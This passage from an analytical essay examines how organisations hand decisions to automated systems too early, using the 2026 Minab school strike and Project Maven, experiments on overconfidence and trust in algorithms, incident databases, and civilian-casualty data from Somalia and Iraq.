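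CNN's sources also described pressure from the top of the Pentagon to supply targets quickly, before the war and in its first weeks. According to Yuan's (2026) Xinhua summary of CNN's reporting, analysts responded by first updating what they called high-level targets, such as aircraft and missile launchers that could threaten American forces. Many low-level targets, including the site at Minab, were still out of date when the war began.

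That order of work made sense for protecting American forces, but it left the fixed sites near civilians until last. Missile launchers can move, so relying on an old record of one usually wastes a missile, whereas an outdated record of a building can lead to an attack on whoever has moved in since.

Waiting would have been unusually valuable here. The site had been in the same place for decades, and the military considered it a minor target. Commanders could have left it off the first day's list until an analyst had looked at a recent image. If commanders worried that sailors and equipment would leave the base once the war started, so that even a day's delay could defeat the purpose of a strike, they had reason to check the base before the war. The United States chose when to attack, so it controlled how much time its analysts had.

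The checking would also have been feasible. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking each one against a recent image takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. According to The New York Times, dozens or even hundreds of intelligence analysts work with such commands.

If the warnings appeared on most of the Iranian entries, they could not have singled out Minab, just as the important warning did not stand out among the 711 on Citigroup's list. But the trader at Citigroup had learned that such warnings were usually harmless, whereas commanders had no comparable reason to think they could safely ignore the instruction to verify a target before attacking it.

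It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally look over planned targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours, but did not establish that anyone did so for Minab.

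### How much was Maven's fault?

In March most officials played down the role of AI. The New York Times reported that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but that officials thought a common human error was more likely. A week later Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists from satellite photographs and other intelligence. They argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared old and new images of the site and a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

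Bloomberg's account in September was less favourable to the technology. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that the causes included overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarises this finding similarly. Maven let staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to alert them to old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no alert about Minab.

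Erfan overstates these findings in his headline by saying that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike. He writes a partisan newsletter, and his own summary lists overreliance as one of several failures.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests that the check was feasible, and that Central Command could have asked for it or done without Maven's speed until it was available. It doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since Palantir may never have promised such a check.

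| Account | Basis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Officials and others briefed on the preliminary findings | Old data that nobody verified; new technology an unlikely cause |
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | Human analysts missed the school; AI might have found it |
| CNN, July | Anonymous sources | Commanders bypassed warnings in a rush to supply targets |
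| Bloomberg, September, as summarised by Erfan | Officials involved in the unpublished review | Old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on Maven |
| Palantir, September | The company's own statement | The data was not its responsibility; no evidence of a software fault |

The accounts disagree less than their headlines suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If Maven took the site from the DIA's database, the original error was human, as Albergotti's sources said. Maven then passed the error on with coordinates and a priority, and officers working at great speed accepted it. Published measurements of Maven's accuracy, discussed later, have little bearing on such a case, because even perfect image recognition would not help if nobody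 applied it to a new image of the site.

The military has also made this mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had relied on old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later told Congress that the agency had maintained its databases less well because its workforce was overstretched.

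Errors in a target database do more harm when strikes are faster. If one entry in 500 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, officers who strike ten unchecked targets a day would expect to hit such a building about once in 50 days, and after the first mistake they could stop and check the rest. At 1,000 targets a day, they would expect to hit two on the first day. Maven may therefore have made the strike more likely even if every part of it worked as designed.

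On the reported facts, the handover was premature, because the military had known for years that its target data was old and still used a system that turned the data into strike plans faster than staff were checking the data. Using Maven to organise plans or find missile launchers may have been sensible.

The Pentagon committed itself further to Maven without waiting for the investigation. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary ordered the system's transfer to the Pentagon's AI office by 8 April, a step towards making it a permanent programme with long-term funding, according to Defense One (2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes could prevent another such strike, but they also rely on the kind of alert that some staff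 had wrongly expected from Maven in February.

### Overconfidence, haste and staff cuts

People at Central Command who expected Maven to spot old intelligence were overconfident in the strict sense, because they believed the system did something it did not do. Their mistake is also a clear example of automation bias, specifically an error of omission.

The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings had been told that the information was unreliable, so their confidence in Maven can't fully explain why they went ahead. Haste is a better explanation. They may have thought that serious errors were unlikely, or they may have accepted such errors in order to move quickly. Nothing published so far shows which.

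These two reports are also hard to reconcile. If the databases were warning users about old intelligence, it is odd that anyone needed Maven to do so. Perhaps Maven did not display the databases' warnings, or perhaps the commanders saw them and the staff who prepared the strikes did not. The first problem would call for a change to the software, and the second for a rule that commanders cannot override.

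A third explanation is that few of the people who might have objected were left. Under orders from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report. Central Command's team reportedly went from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. A full team might still have missed the school among 1,000 targets. But people, not Maven, decided how much checking to do when they cut the team while speeding up the production of targets.

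### The war crimes finding

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports facility in Lamerd, another Iranian town, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

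"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. An honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, and lawyers disagree about whether a reckless one is. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, including steps to verify their targets. Lawfare describes the standard as one of due diligence, not an absolute duty to do everything possible.

The reported warnings therefore matter more to the legal question than Maven does. A commander who relied on a record that seemed current could argue that the mistake was reasonable. That argument is much weaker for a commander who was told to verify the record and had time to do so, but went ahead without verifying it. Saying that a machine recommended the target does not help either if a person had the duty to check it.

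### What secrecy leaves unsettled

By late October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said that month that he believed a person had made the final decision, but EconoTimes described AI's role as unresolved. No official has publicly said who approved the target.

Nearly everything known about the decision comes from anonymous sources. Many of them probably risked their careers to speak, and several outlets agree on the main point, that the target data was old. But the outlets may share sources, so their reports may not be independent. The sources may also have reason to shift blame. An intelligence analyst could stress that commanders ignored the warnings, and a commander could stress that the intelligence was wrong. People who have promoted or opposed military AI also have an interest in what the strike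 seems to show about it.

Knowing when the site was added to the target list for this campaign, and how Maven's users reviewed it, would settle much of the dispute. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not been on an old target list. But the military also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it isn't clear whether the school was among them. Maven's records should show how long users spent on the entry for Minab and what they saw there, including any warning about the date of the intelligence.

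As with the trading firms, investigators can't tell from one disaster how risky the practice behind it was. They would also need to know how many other targets commanders approved despite the warnings. They could learn this by reviewing the other low-level targets struck that week, which might include civilian buildings that received less attention.

After a notable strike, analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence in the third stage of a damage assessment. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered that stage for Minab. They linked this to an episode the year before, when a similar DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official, however, told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and was taking so long because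 the failures went back years.

The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. Senators have repeatedly demanded its release, including in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump said that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, and what they learned might have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran avoid another mistake. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see that information.

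## Experiments on how well people judge a system before using it

Researchers can ask people for predictions and check them afterwards. This avoids a problem faced by investigators of a failed launch or a mistaken strike, who have to reconstruct what officials believed, often from people who have reason to misremember it. Much of this research concerns ordinary forecasts rather than AI, but it gives a better idea of how common misjudgment is than a collection of disasters can.

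### How certain executives and officials are

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys of companies' chief financial officers. Each survey asked hundreds of them for a range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the US stock market's return over the next year. CEPR's *Managers are miscalibrated* gives −3 to 20 per cent as an example of a typical answer. The return should have fallen outside these ranges 20 per cent of the time, but it did so 64 per cent of the time.

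The survey produced more than 13,300 ranges, but they are not independent tests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so one crash could prove nearly all of that quarter's ranges wrong. The finding is more convincing because executives who were too certain about the market were also too certain about their own firms, which they know far better. Their firms also seemed to invest and borrow more, although this correlation can't show that certainty was the cause.

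In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues found that the finance chiefs' forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, but their ranges were too narrow. This error, called overprecision, leaves a deployer unprepared for a rare disaster. The executives did learn something from experience, and gave considerably wider ranges after a return fell outside an earlier one. But they could check their forecasts against the stock market every year, while an official who launches one benefit system in a career may get no such feedback until the harm is done.

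Government officials are also overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

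Friedman graded the officials with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50 per cent every time. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit.

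The officials were also slightly too inclined to believe whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely a statement was to be true and others how likely its opposite was, and the two average probabilities added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. If approvals work the same way, asking "How likely is this program to work?" will produce slightly high estimates, and an office should also ask someone how likely it is to fail.

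### Judging an AI system from a few good answers

A deployer can try out an AI system on only a small part of the work it will do, and has to guess how well it will do the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how a more capable system can produce worse results. In its example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Its user soon notices, gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. Its user sees a few impressive answers, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each kind. It gets 100 of the 300 wrong, even though it can answer everything the first model can.

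Vafa and colleagues asked online volunteers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different one and let them revise their prediction. They collected nearly 19,000 examples and used them to simulate which questions people would give to various models. Larger models did better when mistakes were minor, but the largest could do worse when mistakes were serious, because people became overconfident after brief use. The models tested, which included GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may have fewer odd gaps, but the problem remains for any system whose failures are hard to predict from its successes.

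*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment with 240 participants, also found that people's earlier experience with an AI system affected what they expected of it on unrelated tasks. They then adjusted these expectations less than the new evidence warranted, and participants who thought the system was more accurate delegated more to it. An official who likes a chatbot's letters might therefore expect too much of it at detecting fraud and give too little weight to its first mistakes.

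Using AI can also make executives more confident in their own forecasts. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Because everyone forecast the same share, a different price movement could have changed which group was more accurate, but not which became more confident.

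*Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It's Costing Companies* (Korst, Puntoni and Tambe, 2026) reports that senior executives at large American companies are more optimistic about the returns from AI than the middle managers who have to put it into practice. The managers may be less optimistic because they resent the disruption, so the gap doesn't prove the executives wrong. But it is worrying if bad news fails to reach executives, as in Australia, where the results of the Robodebt pilot got no higher than the level below the head of the department.

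### The METR trial

Few studies directly compare what people believe about an AI tool with what it does for them. The best known comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

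Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39 per cent reduction and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

Participants did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. This may explain why they got even the direction of the effect wrong, despite doing the work themselves. A benefit office that replaces its clerks with a program also can't make this comparison, unless it keeps some clerks deciding cases in parallel.

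The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more programmers.

| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

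The later figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

AI has improved further since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that compared two models on one programming task, found that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

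People may still overestimate how much AI helps them, even if it no longer slows them down. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the published work of two, and both had overstated their gains. Nobody measured the other respondents' output, so the size of any overestimate among them is unknown.

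Using AI on simple tasks can bring almost no benefit. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used AI more often than people predicted they would, but saved no significant time and reported slightly more mental effort than those who worked alone.

The METR trial is good evidence that capable people can misjudge a tool even after using it on their own work. It is weaker evidence about handing over decisions too early, because the programmers were judging their own speed, they kept full control of the work, and other programmers usually reviewed the code before it went into the project.

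### When people distrust algorithms

People can underrate machines as well as overrate them, and deployers often hand decisions over too late rather than too early. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people are likely to underrate AI where it is new and practitioners are still sceptical.

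Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, and ignoring the algorithm made them less accurate.

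These results fit together fairly well. People tend to favour an algorithm when they haven't seen it fail and the alternative is somebody else's judgment. They turn against it after watching it make mistakes, or when it competes with a skill they are proud of. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overrated their own competence relied on AI too little. So overconfidence can hasten a handover if the deployer is too sure of the machine, or delay it if the deployer is too sure of the people it would replace.

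A minister choosing an automated benefit system is usually in the position where people tend to favour algorithms. She has seen a demonstration but few failures, and the system would replace the clerks' judgment, not her own. The clerks are in the opposite position, which may be one reason executives and middle managers disagree about AI.

Turning against a program after one mistake can be rational, since the program will repeat the mistake on every similar claim. If the harm is irreversible and the program has a short record, one strange error can be a good reason to stop using it. Robodebt's officials, by contrast, saw a great many errors and continued the scheme. Perhaps people turn against a program more readily when its errors cost them money, as they did for people betting their own winnings, than when claimants bear the loss.

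### Officers who approve what they don't trust

Experiments with soldiers have found more scepticism than the reports from Gaza suggest. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but explanations of the system's recommendations reduced it. Less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations deserve more trust, and *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes evidence that longer explanations can raise people's confidence in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

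Senior American officers are also selective about which AI systems they trust. In October 2023, Lushenko showed officers at two US war colleges hypothetical AI systems with varying features (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers trusted a system more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

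In an earlier article, however, Lushenko (2023) warned that American officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced weapons they don't trust. Approval is therefore poor evidence of confidence, which matters a great deal for explaining premature handovers. This could also help reconcile *Black Box Warfare* with the accounts of officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. A sceptical officer with a long list and an order to work quickly may approve much the same strikes as a trusting one.

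### Remedies for overconfidence

One popular remedy is the *premortem*, in which the team imagines before a launch that the project has already failed and writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested it on 178 people who were assessing a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that it lowered their confidence more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful only if it was too high, and the experiment couldn't show whether it was. Advocates often claim that imagining failure makes people 30 per cent better at identifying causes. That claim goes back to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which examined the explanations people produced but not whether their forecasts came true.

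*Reference-class forecasting* starts from the record of similar projects. Suppose an office is 97 per cent sure that its program will work, but six of 20 comparable offices had to withdraw theirs. Using this method, the office would start at 70 per cent and move up only for good reasons. In the earlier worked example, that lower estimate is enough to justify running the trial instead of skipping it.

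Britain's Treasury has long asked departments to raise early cost estimates to account for overruns on past projects, by up to 200 per cent for equipment and development. The rule is used on real decisions, but these concern budgets, and without a comparison group it is hard to say how much it has helped. For automated systems, the main obstacle is finding records of how past systems performed, because an office that quietly withdraws a bad program has little reason to publicize it.

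Training has the clearest measured effects. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a briefing, which took about two minutes to read, on how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, an improvement of about 6 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The officials who read the briefing still did worse than someone answering 50 per cent to every question. Friedman surveyed each official only once, so the effect may have worn off within days.

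The benefits of longer training can last. In a four-year forecasting tournament, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of instruction, which covered how to use comparable past cases, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. However, the forecasters regularly learned how their predictions had turned out, and few people who deploy automated systems get that feedback.

None of these experiments measured whether anyone postponed or cancelled the launch of an automated system. A 6 per cent improvement in a score might change a close decision, but a deployer who is 99 per cent sure would need a much larger correction.

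### From volunteers to ministers and commanders

Volunteers are a reasonable substitute for officials in studies of basic overconfidence. Friedman gave one of the surveys to 775 people recruited online, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), he says he has found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

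Volunteers are a worse guide to how professionals treat algorithms, since the professionals in Logg and colleagues' research behaved differently from the public. They are an even worse guide to what an institution will do. Officials answering a survey give quick, intuitive answers, whereas a real proposal usually passes through colleagues, lawyers and superiors. This review can remove overconfidence or even reverse it. Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes's analysis of 1,514 forecasts, made by Canadian intelligence analysts as part of their work, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. But review can also make overconfidence worse if everyone involved shares the same view or fears the same boss.

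Volunteers also don't face the pressures of real decisions, such as an upcoming election or a commander waiting for targets. Experimenters can measure how wrong a minister's estimate of an error rate is, but they can't tell whether she would still have launched the program if she had known the true rate.

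## Counts and comparisons across systems in use

Investigations of disasters such as Knight Capital, Robodebt and the Minab strike can show how a handover fails, but not how often.

They can also make a common practice look like a cause. Suppose officials ignored an internal warning in eight of ten failed launches. If they also ignored a warning in 80 of 100 successful launches, then launches fail about 9 per cent of the time with or without an ignored warning. If they ignored a warning in only 20 of the successful launches, the failure rate is 29 per cent after an ignored warning and 2 per cent otherwise. The ten failures are the same in both cases, so judging whether the warnings mattered requires data on the successes too.

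### Systems that no inquiry examined

Some deployers notice that a system doesn't work and withdraw it. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Officials' doubts about effectiveness played a part in about half of these cases. The count includes only systems that left a public trace, so it omits any bad program that an office switched off without telling anyone.

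Public registers of government algorithms could fill this gap, but many are incomplete. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, and by January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The US government's 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. It had a category for retired systems, so readers could count some withdrawals, but it left out the Defense Department. It also covered only AI, so it might not have included a program like Robodebt's, which mostly did simple arithmetic.

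Registers typically describe what a system is for and how staff use it. They rarely give the number of decisions it makes or the share that turn out to be wrong, so even a complete register could not provide a failure rate.

Driverless cars are an exception, because American regulators require companies to report crashes and some companies publish the miles driven. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the driverless-car company Waymo, compared the crash rate of its cars over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes in which someone was thought to have been seriously injured or killed. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so even this record was too short to compare deaths. A benefit office or an army with far fewer cases will find it even harder to measure its rarest and worst errors.

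### How many systems decide without review

Surveys of organisations that use automated systems can also find systems that never made the news. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms about their uses of AI. The firms reported that 55 per cent of these uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

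A McKinsey survey published in March 2025 suggests that businesses in general check AI output less consistently. Of respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27 per cent said staff reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said staff checked a fifth of it or less. Much of that output was probably text and images whose errors are easy to correct, so the survey is weak evidence about irreversible decisions.

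In both surveys, firms described their own practices, so a manager may have sincerely reported that a person reviews every case even if that person has only 20 seconds for each. Both surveys predate the wide use of AI agents, so the share of systems acting alone has probably grown.

### What incident databases can count

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the two best-known databases. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit reports, had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor, which sorts news stories automatically, had 9,218.

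An incident has to pass six filters to be counted. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If 70 per cent of cases pass each filter, the database records about 12 per cent of all incidents. If 90 per cent pass each one, it records 53 per cent. Better reporting could therefore more than quadruple the count while the number of incidents stayed the same.

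The filters also make some kinds of harm more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to record sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers but miss slow harm to people with little money or publicity. Wrong benefit decisions often cause this slower harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, likewise warns that databases overrepresent large AI companies from the English-speaking world.

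Entries also vary in scale, from a single wrongful arrest to, as with Robodebt, debts claimed from hundreds of thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries covered two conversations for 2024 and between 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025, because a few of the 2025 entries described whole patterns of use.

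Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends instead of totals, because a constant bias cancels out. They also recommend estimating usage separately, because wider use alone can raise a count. This is sound, but the bias may not stay constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident, and that one such volunteer described stopping when the articles became repetitive or time ran out.

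These databases help identify the kinds of failure that occur and give a minimum count, but they can't show what share of handovers fail.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

A better comparison would follow the same organization before and after it adopted a system. Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, attempted this for Project Maven in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), relying on reporting by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, dates the arrival of Maven's image recognition in Somalia to December 2017, when American special forces were stationed at Baledogle airbase and fighting the armed group al-Shabaab.

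Airwars records alleged US strikes and reports of the civilians they harmed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The deaths per strike below are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
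| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the rate is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, so the change to one in five could easily be chance.

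The biggest rival explanation is a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* describes a dramatic rise in reported air strikes after the March directive. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before. Maven reached Somalia only in the eleventh month of his first year.

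The change of rules also makes the two periods hard to compare. The "before" period includes about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the looser ones, while the "after" period is entirely under the looser ones. Deaths per strike could therefore have risen even if Maven had no effect. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be fairer, although nine months may include too few strikes for a clear answer.

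Attribution is another problem, because the United States was not the only country bombing Somalia. A UN analysis quoted in an article archived by News Sniffer described 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, of which 14 had US support. The analysis attributed 42 of the 57 civilian casualties to Kenyan forces.

The number of strikes is only partly a rival explanation, though, because Maven was meant to find more targets faster and may have led to some of the additional strikes. Deaths per strike are the right measure of whether Maven made each strike more dangerous to civilians, but its overall effect has to be judged by total deaths. Nobody outside the military can tell how many of the strikes would have happened without it.

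Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they are equally poor evidence that Maven increased harm. With a list of the strikes that used Maven, researchers could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, but the list is classified.

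The military made one exception in February 2024, when an official at US Central Command said that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the United States has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but that its Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates last year.

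### Maven's accuracy against that of human analysts

The best-known measurements of Maven come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps's analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, Bloomberg reported in 2024. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

Other published figures vary widely with the setting. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported about 80 per cent accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny relays Manson's account that the first models scored below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood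 out less against the jungle than against dusty ground. A commander who relied on the Afghan figure in the Philippines would have been badly overconfident, even though the original test was accurate.

These figures are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so it would be a mistake to assume that today's Maven misses two tanks in five. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison with human analysts, even though *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system is now in use on that scale. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where the algorithms are reliable and where commanders have chosen not to rely on them.

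A newer score would still leave out much of what matters to civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home, and that the attack killed his friends and took his arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal error was treating the people in it as enemies.

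### How often people make the same mistakes

Human analysts also mistake civilians for enemies. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts followed a man's car for about eight hours, believing he was planning a bombing. Airwars reported that in Somalia in 2016, before Project Maven began, officials accused the United States of killing 22 local soldiers and civilians in one strike.

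These cases were again chosen because they went wrong, but there is also a human error rate from Iraq. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes for The New York Times Magazine in 2017 and found that one in five of the American-led coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian. The rate from the coalition's own figures was about one in 157. The strikes took place between April 2016 and June 2017, before Maven reached Iraq. The one-in-five rate is similar to the later one for Somalia, but the two are not directly comparable because site visits can uncover deaths that never reached the news.

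The gap between the journalists' count and the coalition's also matters for judging AI. A military that used its own count as the human baseline could think its analysts were about 30 times more careful than they were, and reject a better machine. If it counted the machine's errors in the same way, it could approve one that was far too dangerous.

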